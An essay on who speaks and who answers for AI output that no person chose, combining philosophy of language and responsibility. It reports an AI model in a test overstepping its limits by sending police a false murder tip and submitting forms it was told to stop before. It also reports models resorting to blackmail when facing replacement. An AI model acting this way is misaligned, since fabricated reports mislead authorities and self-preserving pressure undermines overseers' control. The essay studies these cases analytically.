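# Who is speaking when an AI system says something nobody chose

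## How a sentence that nobody chose comes to be said

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, respond to text by generating more text, a word or part of a word at a time. In most uses, no person reads the result before it reaches its audience. Some of that text accuses real people of crimes, commits a company to a refund or takes a side on a moral question. It is often unclear who said such a sentence and who has to answer for it, whereas this is usually clear when the sentence comes from a human author or a company spokesman. Philosophers of language, moral philosophers and lawyers have each applied their own methods to the problem.

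An *unchosen utterance* is an output whose particular words or message no person selected or approved before delivery. The definition mentions only persons, so it leaves open whether the model chose anything. Three parties are usually involved. The *developer* trains the model, the *deployer* offers it in a product, and the *user* types the request. One company may fill two or all three of these roles.

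### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia Police Department's website for unsolved murders received a message that began "I may have information regarding this case." The message described seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, and there was no witness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes Haiku 4.5 as one of the company's small, fast models and as particularly good at coding and operating a computer.

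Anthropic was running an automated test at the time. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was supposed to make up sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. Its instructions forbade logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive". ABC News quotes the company conceding that they did not forbid submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields blank. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the page contained no description of a perpetrator, so the remembered stranger could not have matched one.

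The department's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody there reviewed it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing old test records. The company shut down the test and added a validation step for future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, or on the 8th by Anthropic's account. The department called the delay unacceptable and also objected to a machine presenting invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

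Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms among four kinds of misbehaviour and rates the real-world impact of all four as minimal. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as writing about the tip that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". The company added that further analysis might change this view.

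People at Anthropic contributed to the tip by choosing to run the test, to run it on the live web and to write that particular list of prohibitions. A random procedure picked the page, which police staff had written, including the street name and the appeal to witnesses. The model generated the task, the witness and the sighting. No one at Anthropic decided to contact the police about a murder, and no one there read the message before it was sent. Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user, so a division of work among several companies cannot explain why nobody chose the message.

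### From training text to reply

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to assign a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) after a stretch of text. The developer starts by collecting an enormous amount of text, such as web pages, books, and computer code. A training program gives the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Training aims to minimize the average of a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* approaches 0.

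The people who wrote the training texts chose their own words, for their own readers. The developer decides which texts to include and in what proportions. Nobody sets the model's individual parameters by hand, and nobody can tell from reading them which sentences they will make more likely.

A model at this stage will continue any text in any voice. Given a question, it may produce four more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Further training turns it into an assistant. Staff, contractors and other models write sample replies or grade the model's own, and the training program makes the kind of reply that scored well more probable. People do choose particular sentences here, but only as training examples. The model carries a tendency from those examples into later conversations, and the graders never see the sentences it later produces. During this training, the developer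 also settles the *persona*, the character in whose voice the model replies, with a name, a manner and something like a set of values.

The deployer then adds instructions, a block of text placed before the conversation that users normally don't see. An airline might write that the assistant handles bookings, keeps a friendly tone and follows the attached refund policy. The deployer also decides which tools the model can operate, such as a web browser, and whether a filter or a person checks the output. Such instructions shift the probabilities, often greatly, but don't guarantee anything. In another of its tests, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times the model submitted the form anyway because, according to the company as quoted by Novaknown, it expected "an additional confirmation page".

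How much the user decides varies widely. Someone who asks for a sentence to be repeated word for word has chosen the sentence, while someone who asks who runs the local planning office has chosen only the topic. When a model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own, much of the text it responds to comes from the pages it opens rather than from the deployer or the user. The street name in the Philadelphia tip came from the page, and the first-person form of the message probably did too, since the page asked anyone who knew something to come forward. Novaknown writes that "the model wrote back as that person."

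Once all this text is in place, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. In an invented example, after "I recall seeing" the token "someone" has probability 0.5, "a" has 0.3, "nothing" has 0.01, and thousands of other tokens share the rest. The program appends the drawn token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less probable tokens. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. When *T* is 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become roughly 0.94 and 0.06. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top token approaches one.

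Nobody chooses the sentence because people act on every stage of the process except the one where the words are settled. Random sampling explains why two identical questions get different answers, but it doesn't seem to be the reason nobody chooses the sentence. At temperature zero, the choice of words is no longer random and the same input gives the same output (apart from some numerical noise), yet still no person has picked the sentence or knows what it will be until it appears.

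Haiku 4.5 is also what Anthropic calls a hybrid reasoning model, which means it can write out its working before it replies. It generates the working token by token, the same way it generates the reply. But the working reads like deliberation and affects the reply, so anyone who wants to argue that the model itself chose its words will start there.

### One in a million, a hundred times

The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. For example, if a false statement that a named councillor took bribes is ten tokens long, and each token has a one-in-four chance at its turn, the statement has about a one-in-a-million chance (1 in 1,048,576) of appearing in a given reply.

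Suppose the service produces 100 million replies, also an invented figure. The expected number of appearances is 100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100. About 95% of the time, the actual count would fall between about 80 and 120. The chance that the sentence never appears is (1 − 0.000001) raised to the power 100,000,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so it is nearly certain to appear somewhere even though nobody chose it.

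Most real prompts give the councillor sentence almost no chance of appearing, while a few give it a much higher chance than the example's one in a million. This doesn't change the expected count, which depends only on the average. But the near-certainty that the sentence will appear depends on the replies being roughly independent of one another. If the sentence only comes up in answers to questions about one news story, it may appear thousands of times in a week, or never if the story doesn't break.

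A developer could know in advance that false accusations of about this kind would occur at about this rate, much as an insurer can estimate the rate of house fires without knowing which houses will burn. Nobody could know which conversation would contain this particular accusation, on which day, or who would read it. The developer could not even have predicted its wording, since it is one of an astronomical number of possible sentences.

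The invented figures seem plausible in size when compared with published ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's findings about its Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002% of completions. That is fewer than two in a million, but it could still mean up to 200 cases in 100 million completions, not counting any that the monitoring missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a single review of past records at the company covered 481 million transcripts.

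### Sentence, message, disposition, risk

"Nobody chose it" can be true or false of the same event, because "it" can refer to at least four things a person might choose.

A speaker can choose a *sentence*, the exact string of words, or only a *message*, which many different sentences can carry. A manager who tells a press officer to deny the rumour has chosen a message and left the sentence to someone else. A message can be far more likely than any one sentence that carries it. If a thousand wordings would all accuse the councillor of taking bribes, and each has a one-in-a-million chance, then the accusation has a chance of about one in a thousand per reply, and 100 million replies should contain about 100,000 of them. The improbability of a particular wording is therefore a poor excuse for the accusation. Almost everything a model produces is extremely unlikely in this sense. Even a dull,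 accurate reply of a hundred tokens has a probability of around 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ if each token has a one-in-four chance.

A *disposition* is a standing tendency to produce a certain kind of message in certain circumstances, and it shows up as a rate. Anthropic's blackmail tests are a clear example. In 2025 the company placed models in a simulated firm and gave them signs that they were about to be replaced. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested. Anthropic reworked its safety training, and heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports the company's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed this evaluation without attempting blackmail. Nobody chose the blackmailing sentences, but the company measured the tendency, disliked it and removed it, at least under the conditions of the test. So people can choose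 a disposition without choosing the sentences that express it.

They choose it piecemeal, though. Blackmail scores reached zero with the same model that invented a murder witness nine months after its release. Anthropic plainly wanted a model that finishes its tasks, but there is no sign that it wanted one that sends false reports to the police. The false reporting looks like a by-product of the tendency to finish tasks, in a setting that the training had not covered well. Fortune reports that, since the incident, the company has said it is modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. Once a developer knows about a tendency and has some way to change it, leaving it in place starts to look like a choice too.

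The *risk* that such things will be said depends not only on the disposition but also on how many replies the system produces and whether anything checks or blocks them before they take effect. If the invented model runs a thousand times instead of 100 million, the expected number of councillor sentences drops from 100 to 0.001, even though the model is unchanged. People can therefore choose a level of risk without changing the model, and people at Anthropic did so twice. They first connected the test to live websites, with form submission allowed and no human check. In October, after reviewing the incidents, they turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny says it will stay off until the company has confirmed that its monitoring works. Haiku 4.5 still had the same tendencies after this change, but it could no longer reach a police form from inside a test.

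In the Philadelphia case, no person chose the sentence or the message. No one seems to have chosen the disposition either, though Anthropic had shaped it. Someone did choose to run a test that carried the risk. How much that choice matters depends on whether the people who made it had thought of a false witness statement, or anything like one, and it isn't clear from the public accounts whether they had. People often run risks they haven't noticed, and whether they have chosen those risks is disputed.

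### Candidates for the speaker

If the tip had a speaker, there are six places to look.

The people who wrote the training text supplied the patterns. Nobody would call them the speakers of the Philadelphia tip, whose phrases are common in crime dramas, but such writers have been blamed in another case. Anthropic attributed the blackmail to "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", in a statement that heise quotes, and Elon Musk responded by accepting part of the blame, as Rogelberg reported in *‘Maybe me too’* (2026). Accepting some blame for influencing a model is very different from having said what the model said. A novelist whose villain writes a ransom note has not demanded money from anyone, and that doesn't change if a model later generates a similar note.

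The developer has a better claim to be the speaker, since it shaped the system's tendencies and released it. The well-known difficulty is that the developer did not know what the output would be and might have disowned it on sight. The deployer put the model in front of an audience, often under its own brand, so a customer who reads a reply on an airline's website has good reason to take it as the airline's. The user prompted the particular reply and sometimes dictated its content, though a user who asks an innocent question is more naturally the audience. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user, and the audience was a police department that had not asked for a chatbot.

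The remaining two candidates are the model and the persona, which are easy to confuse. The model is the trained network. It produced the words in a causal sense, but it can run in thousands of copies at once and will generate the words of a pirate or a tax adviser as readily as those of an assistant. The persona is the character, in this case Claude. People who say "Claude told me so" usually mean the character, which has the stable manner and apparent opinions they expect of a speaker, but it may not exist in a sense that would let it speak.

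The tip adds a complication. The "I" in "I recall seeing" meant, if anyone, an anonymous Philadelphian who had been on a certain street at a certain time, not Claude. That person did not exist. A model trained to write as one character had written as another, created in the text itself, and the police form had no way to show this. The tip named none of the six candidates as its speaker.

### Four questions about one tip

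Much of the disagreement over cases like this comes from treating four questions as one: what the words mean, whose *speech act* they were, who is morally to blame, and who is legally liable. A speech act is something done in saying something, such as asserting, promising or warning. Being liable means having to pay or put things right under the law.

The answers can differ even in ordinary cases. When an interpreter translates a minister's threat into French, the interpreter produces the words, but the minister makes the threat. A newspaper may have to pay damages over a reader's letter that its editor printed in good faith. A child who repeats an insult without understanding it has said something with a clear meaning, but few people would blame the child.

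Anthropic and the Philadelphia police were to some extent answering different questions. The company's remark about example content bears on whether anything was trying to deceive anyone, and perhaps on whether the text was a genuine report or only an example of one. The police complained about what had arrived in their records. Novaknown sides with the police because a tip box has no means of separating examples from testimony. That is a good reason to hold that the department received a false tip, but a weaker reason to hold that somebody lied. It also leaves open who should have prevented the tip and who would have been liable if detectives had acted on it.

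The most obvious defence, that no one meant it, bears on all four questions. The phrase has several senses, and in some of them it is true of the Philadelphia tip. But concluding that no one has to answer for the tip takes further premises about speech, blame and law, each of which is open to challenge. The question of meaning comes first, because if the words meant nothing, there was no accusation, promise or report for anyone to be responsible for. A detective who opened the message would have understood it easily, and a theory of meaning has to explain how that was possible with no witness behind it.

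## Whether words mean anything if no one meant them

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot about a councillor named Helen Marsh, and it replies, "Helen Marsh took bribes." She took none, and no person chose the sentence, but anyone who reads English knows what it accuses her of. Some philosophers and literary critics think that, strictly speaking, there is nothing to understand, because marks that nobody meant only look like words. Their argument depends on what it takes for a person to mean something.

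### Speaker meaning and sentence meaning

The standard account comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, in *Meaning* (1957). Spots on the skin can mean measles, and three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full. If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles, but the three rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and that of the bell nonnatural. Only nonnatural meaning can be false, so a false accusation must have it. An engineer might treat the Marsh sentence as a symptom, a sign that some web page got into the training data, but a symptom has only natural meaning and so can't be a false accusation.

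*Speaker meaning* is what a particular person means by an utterance on a particular occasion. Grice built his definition by trying weaker ones and finding cases that broke them. Someone who leaves B's handkerchief near a murder scene intends the detective to believe that B is the murderer, but hasn't told the detective anything. Making the intention open doesn't fix this. Herod, presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist, wants her to believe that John is dead and wants her to see that he wants it, yet the head would convince her whatever she thought of his intentions. A photograph of a man being too familiar with someone's wife works in the same way, since it would alarm the husband even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the scene will alarm him only if he thinks the artist is trying to inform him and not just doodling. So a person who means that Helen Marsh took bribes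 has three nested intentions:

1. that the audience believe that Marsh took bribes;
2. that the audience recognise that the speaker intends them to believe it;
3. that this recognition be part of what brings them to believe it.

A resident who tells a reporter "Helen Marsh took bribes" normally has all three, but when the chatbot produces the same sentence, no person has any of them. The developer's staff may never have heard of Marsh, and the user only asked a question.

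*Sentence meaning* is what the words mean in the language, whoever produces them. Grice wanted to explain this through intentions too, but those of people in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes his plan as deriving a sentence's lasting meaning from what speakers have intended when they produced it on particular occasions. "Took bribes" means what it does because of what English speakers use it to get across. It doesn't obviously follow that whoever or whatever produces a sentence today must intend anything. Grice was willing to say that a traffic light's change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, though he found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the city corporation, meant this by that particular change. He added that there still seemed to be some reference to somebody's intentions, which raises the question of how much of this reference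 a chatbot's sentence needs in order to mean something.

### Five ways of not meaning it

In everyday life "no one meant it" is an excuse, and people use it for at least five different facts.

"No one meant it" can mean that no one intended those particular words. Suppose a witness at a public inquiry says that Marsh "took brides from half the builders in town" when she meant "bribes." The slip excuses the wrong word but not the accusation, which she intended and everybody in the room understood. Almost any chatbot output could be defended by saying that no one intended its words, but that defense is just as weak.

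A misprint can produce a *message* that no one intended. A reporter writes that an inquiry found Marsh did not take bribes, and the word "not" drops out in printing. The reporter can fairly deny having accused Marsh or lied. But her neighbours have read, in clear English, that an inquiry found she took bribes. The newspaper owes her a correction, and someone may have been careless. Of the ordinary cases, this is the closest to the chatbot's sentence. The main difference is that the reporter meant something else, so everyone can tell what the sentence should have been, whereas the chatbot's sentence has no intended version to correct it against.

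If "no one meant it" means that no one *believed* it, the usual explanation is a lie, and the phrase excuses nothing. A rival who invents the bribery story about Marsh has still accused her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* makes the same point about promises: someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still promised. If none of a developer's staff ever thought Marsh corrupt, they held no mistaken opinion about her, and if none of them knew what the chatbot was telling people, they weren't lying either. But neither fact shows that the chatbot's sentence contained no accusation.

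A tactless guest asks Marsh's elderly father how the bribery inquiry is going, not knowing that the family has kept it from him. The guest chose the words and the message and believed there was an inquiry, but didn't want the *effect*. That excuses the guest from a charge of cruelty, though perhaps not from one of thoughtlessness. It doesn't change what the guest meant. On Grice's account, only the speaker's primary intention counts towards meaning, not any further effects the speaker hopes for or dreads.

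Finally, perhaps no one *endorses* the claim any longer, as when the resident who accused Marsh on Monday takes it back on Wednesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people can withdraw a claim in a way that they can't withdraw a punch. Once they do, they no longer have to defend it. But the retraction doesn't undo the accusation's effects on Monday and Tuesday, or its effects on listeners who never hear the retraction, and it presupposes that there was a claim to take back.

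Judging by the public accounts, "no one meant it" is true of the Philadelphia tip in all five ways, if we count only people. Nobody at Anthropic chose the message, believed in the witness, wanted to mislead detectives or stood by the tip afterwards. This is considerable evidence of the staff's honesty, but it doesn't imply that the tip was meaningless, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own argument.

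### The poem on the beach and the ant in the sand

In *Against Theory* (1982), the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone walking on a beach who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" written in the sand. A wave washes up and leaves the second stanza. According to *Against Theory, now with bots!*, an essay that defends their argument, the walker can explain this in only two ways. Either some agent made the marks (the living sea, say, or Wordsworth's ghost), or erosion and percolation did. A walker who settles on erosion must conclude that the marks "merely seem to resemble words." Knapp and Michaels themselves conclude that, because language requires intention, whether computers can speak depends entirely on whether they can have intentions.

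Critics of the argument often start from the experience of reading the poem. Toril Moi, whom the essay quotes, wonders how she is supposed to turn the words back into mere marks once she has recognised them. The essay replies that anyone who reads them as words is already treating them as intended. That may well be right about the psychology of reading, but it shows only that readers imagine an author, not that the words need one.

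The argument is weaker where it offers only a choice between an agent and an accident. If erosion produced the poem, it did so by an enormous coincidence, because the sand had no connection with Wordsworth or English. A chatbot, however, writes fluent English because training repeatedly adjusted the model to match what English speakers had written. So a mechanical process with no intention at the moment of production can still produce English *because* people have used English to mean things.

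Hilary Putnam's *Brains in a vat* uses a similar example to support a different conclusion. An ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill, but the resemblance doesn't make the line a picture of him. Putnam was arguing towards a causal theory, on which the line fails to represent Churchill because nothing connects it with him in the right way. He thought it too quick to say that the ant lacks a mind and only minds can make one thing stand for another, since "just postulating mysterious powers of mind solves nothing." If the ant's problem is the missing connection, a language model may not share it.

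*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for strict intentionalism, the view that an utterance has no literal meaning unless its producer has suitable intentions. In one example, a woman sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners think she has said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though the natural reading was the other one.

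They then extend the point from ambiguous words to all words. A string of letters could belong to any of infinitely many possible languages, and they hold that only the producer's attitudes can determine which one. These attitudes needn't be conscious or sophisticated, so even a small child can have them. They argue that a language model can't, because it works on numbered tokens, learns only which tokens tend to follow which, and encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever kind of bat is in question.

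The claim about vectors holds only for the model's starting point. Current chatbots run on a kind of network called a transformer, in which each layer revises the vectors to reflect the surrounding words, so "bat" in a sentence about caves ends up with a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. This removes one reason for saying that the model couldn't intend anything, though it doesn't prove that it does. The Sita example shows only that a speaker's intention can override the natural reading, which leaves open whether the natural reading counts when there is no speaker.

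### Meaning from the history of a word

*Externalism* is the view that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the user's head, such as how other people have used it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this view to language models using two examples. In the first, a student called Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, and Luke texts this claim to a friend. In the second, ants at a picnic wander into a pattern that spells the same words.

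The ants' pattern isn't about anybody. Luke's text is a false statement about Peano, even though the only person who fits what Luke believes is Kurt Gödel, who did prove the result. So Luke's beliefs can't be what connects the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the connection comes from a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. A model trained on the same sentence has received a name with the same history. If that is enough, a chatbot can refer to Helen Marsh, and so can falsely accuse her, even when everything in its training data about her is wrong.

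Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled the matter. Their thesis concerns the model's words and leaves open whether the model itself refers to anyone, and it depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye question whether it does, citing the philosopher Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. To borrow a name, a person must intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some minimal, implicit intention of this sort may be necessary, and leave open whether models have it. But the aardvark's owner has decided to use the name differently, so the example shows that a new intention can break the link with the emperor. It is less clear that having no intention either way would also break it.

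Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing, because the machine preserves what Carson wrote. A language model recombines its sources, and quite possibly nobody wrote "Helen Marsh took bribes" before the chatbot produced it. But new sentences are normal in any language, and if the name and the verb phrase keep their meanings, English grammar determines what they mean together.

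Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were the same as those of English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same parameters and produce the same output. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept this and reply that the output would mean something different in that community. Putnam argued for this kind of result with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People there use the word "water" for that stuff, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry.

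In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) extend externalism from human speakers to AI systems. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550. The bank tells her that the number measures her creditworthiness, and she asks what makes it mean that. Part of the answer is that the programmers fitted the network to scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same program might have predicted people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever propose that a name in a system's output can stand for whatever was the dominant causal source of the information associated with it in training, even if no one intended it to.

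Shared names are a problem for this proposal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a model whose information under the name "Muhammad" comes mostly from texts about a famous boxer. When it tells another Muhammad his credit score, the name would refer to the boxer. Suppose, similarly, that a different Helen Marsh, an official in another country, really did take bribes, and that most of the training text under that name is about her. The chatbot's reply to a question about the councillor would then be a true statement about the official, though people in the councillor's town would take it to be about the councillor. The obvious fix is to let the user's question, which had already picked out the councillor, help determine whom the reply is about. The reply's meaning would then depend partly on how a person reading it would understand it.

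### Meaning from a reasonable reader

Some writers hold that the reader alone determines meaning. The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover, whom *Against Theory, now with bots!* quotes, argue that meaning "resides in the receiver of information" and that a machine's lack of intentions therefore doesn't matter. Taken literally, this view makes misreading impossible. If one suspicious resident took "Helen Marsh chairs the planning committee" as a coded reference to bribery, the sentence would become an accusation.

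A better version appeals to how a competent, informed reader would take the text. *Texts Without Authors*, a paper on literature written by AI, argues that readers can be wrong. *Animal Farm* isn't an allegory of the 2016 US election, even if a reader sees one in it. The paper considers six theories of what determines a literary work's meaning and rejects four because they depend on an actual author. One of the remaining two appeals to linguistic convention alone. The other, which the paper favors, appeals to an informed audience's best hypothesis about what an imagined author with full command of the language would have meant.

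The paper is about literary meaning, but the two theories can also be applied to plainer prose. "Helen Marsh took bribes" means the same thing under both, but they can differ over a hint. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Since Marsh joined the planning committee, builders have had no trouble getting permits, and she has bought a second house." By convention, this reports facts about permits and a house. An imagined author who put those facts side by side would probably be suggesting corruption. If a journalist had written it, there would also be a fact about what the journalist was suggesting. If no one meant it, what it suggests depends only on how a reasonable reader would take it, and reasonable readers may differ. So "no one meant it" is a better objection to a claim that a chatbot insinuated something than to a claim about what it plainly stated.

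### An accusation with nobody behind it

It makes sense, then, to say that no one meant a sentence and still complain about what it means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone testing a microphone in a windowless room says "It's raining," and it happens to be raining. The person has said something true without asserting anything. No one asserted the misprint about Marsh either, but it is false and it harms her. Likewise, a chatbot can produce a sentence that means Marsh took bribes when no one meant that, and the sentence can still be false and lose her the next election.

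First-person sentences are harder to interpret without a speaker, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking or writing. If nobody was speaking in the Philadelphia tip, it is unclear whom its "I" referred to, and so what would have made the message true. But a reader can tell whom "Helen Marsh took bribes" accuses without knowing where it came from.

A strict intentionalist can reply that the microphone and the misprint both involve people who were using English, so neither shows that a string can have meaning with no language user behind it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the chatbot's reader to someone who finds an ant's trail that looks like an English sentence. The reader supplies what they call *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the marks. The pretence is often useful. For example, a reader who asks whether any mammals can fly, and takes "bat" in the reply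 to mean the animal, ends up with a true belief.

This answer underrates the people behind the chatbot. Nobody decides each time a traffic light turns red, but red still means "stop" because people set the lights up for drivers to read that way. Likewise, a developer builds and sells a chatbot for people to read as answering them in English. So people intended its output to be read as English, even when nobody had any intentions about Helen Marsh. A strict intentionalist could reply that the analogy fails because the traffic engineers chose each signal's message, while the developer chose none. That difference is real, but it concerns speaker meaning, which the developer's critics can concede was missing.

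Even if the strict view is right, Marsh could restate her complaint to fit it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe a model's "hallucinations" as sentences that are "false, on their most natural interpretation." Marsh could argue that readers will interpret the chatbot's sentence in the most natural way, that many will believe it, and that the developer could have expected both. She would have to give up saying that the chatbot's words literally accused her, but her reputation would suffer just as much. The developer could hardly rely on the pretence when it sells the chatbot's correct answers and then object to it when an answer is false.

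## Whether a chatbot can assert or promise, and what the speaker would be

When a chatbot writes "Helen Marsh took bribes," the sentence can have its ordinary meaning even if nobody has accused her. The same false sentence could appear in a grammar exercise or a play without anyone asserting it. Whether the chatbot's sentence is an assertion, and whether "I'll refund your fare by Friday" is a promise, depends on what a speaker must do or be besides producing meaningful words.

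### What a speaker does with a sentence

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts involved in speaking in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). The *locutionary* act is saying something with a certain meaning. The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as reporting, warning or promising. The *perlocutionary* act is the effect the speaker has on the audience by saying it, such as convincing or alarming them. A resident who tells a reporter that Marsh took bribes has accused her even if the reporter doesn't believe it.

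The words of the Philadelphia murder tip are on record, and they misled no detective, but it is uncertain what illocutionary act, if any, the model performed. If it was only producing example content, as Anthropic suggested, the message was a sample tip, much as the name on a sample bank card isn't a customer's. Austin also thought that acts such as warning need *uptake*, meaning that the audience has to take the words as a warning. Nobody at the department read the tip when it arrived, so by his standard it may not have been a report even if the model was trying to make one.

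Austin's student John Searle set out in *Speech Acts* (1969) what has to hold for particular acts to succeed. Simplified, his conditions for assertions and promises are these:

| Condition | Asserting that Marsh took bribes | Promising a refund by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Any claim about how things are | A future act of the speaker |
| Preparatory | The speaker has evidence, and the hearer doesn't obviously know already | The hearer wants the refund, and it wouldn't obviously happen anyway |
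| Sincerity | The speaker believes it | The speaker intends to pay |
| Essential | The words count as vouching that it is so | The words count as taking on an obligation to pay |

A speaker who fails only the sincerity condition has still asserted or promised, but one who fails the essential condition has done neither. So a chatbot could assert that Marsh took bribes without believing it. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams thought belief matters in another way, because a liar could have chosen to be honest. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) quotes his remark that assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". On this view, something that can't have beliefs can't lie, and so can't assert anything.

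### Four accounts of assertion

Philosophers disagree about what makes an utterance an assertion. Some point to the speaker's attitudes, and others to a norm that governs the act, the commitments the speaker takes on, or the function of the words.

*Attitude* accounts are the least favourable to chatbots. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, starts from the view that asserting something requires nested intentions like Grice's, the first being to make the audience believe it. Nobody can intend to produce a belief without some idea of what a belief is. Tiehen argues that language models have no such idea, because understanding beliefs and desires means understanding what they cause, and models can't learn about causes from statistics alone. For instance, church records from Murcia in Spain show that rain was 71% more likely on days when the local church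 had prayed for it within the past month. Droughts explain the pattern, since they lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain, but the correlation alone fits equally well with the theory that prayer works.

The weak point is the step from this example to language models. Their training text contains correlations, but also people's explanations of droughts and reports of controlled experiments. A model that runs a program, changes a line and runs it again also does more than observe. Tiehen acknowledges that researchers dispute the claim about causes, and largely takes it as a premise.

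There is also some evidence that models have states resembling beliefs. Williams and Bayne cite experiments on two of Meta's LLaMA models, in which researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers altered this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. This doesn't show that the models believe things as people do, but it makes it harder to deny outright that they have beliefs.

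On a *norm* account, assertion is the act that a particular rule governs, as chess is the game that the rules of chess govern. The rule might be "assert only what you know" or "assert only what you believe". Someone who breaks the rule has made a bad assertion, but a loudspeaker that plays a false announcement hasn't broken any rule, because the rule doesn't apply to loudspeakers. Whether a chatbot can assert anything then depends on what makes the rule apply to something. It might have to understand the rule, accept it, or be open to punishment for breaking it.

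*Commitment* accounts define assertion as taking on a duty to give reasons when challenged, to avoid contradicting the claim and to withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong. Within a conversation, current chatbots do much of what this duty requires. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens points out that people who get an email promising them something or offering them a job can no longer be sure that a person wrote it. They can stop treating such emails as promises and offers until they know the author is human, which would disrupt a lot of ordinary business, or they can accept that a machine's words can have the force of a promise or an offer. Cousens favours the second course and proposes that an utterance's force lies in its contribution to the "conversational score", a running record of where the participants stand. This would let a chatbot's words create a promise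 without any intention behind them. If the chatbot promises a refund, though, somebody has to owe it, and the idea of a score doesn't by itself settle who that is.

The fourth account defines an assertion by its *function*, which is to be true or to inform. Many chatbot outputs fit this account, since people keep using chatbots partly because the answers are right often enough. But by itself the account is too broad, because a smoke alarm has the function of indicating smoke, and few people would say it makes assertions.

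### The thermometer with a complaints button

The most developed argument against chatbot assertion combines the function and norm accounts. It comes from Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, and has four steps:

1. To be able to assert, a system must produce outputs with *descriptive functions*, which means that they are supposed to be true or informative. A model that has only learned to predict text fails this test, because its outputs are only supposed to be probable. Further training for correctness, or for sticking to reliable sources, may give a model outputs of the right kind.
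2. Assertion is a social practice with norms, and to take part in it a system must be open to sanction by those it deals with.
3. Being open to sanction requires that others keep track of the system's credibility, that the system is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for it.
4. People do keep track of how reliable chatbots are. Some chatbots may be sensitive to this, since human ratings shape them in training. But there is little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for them.

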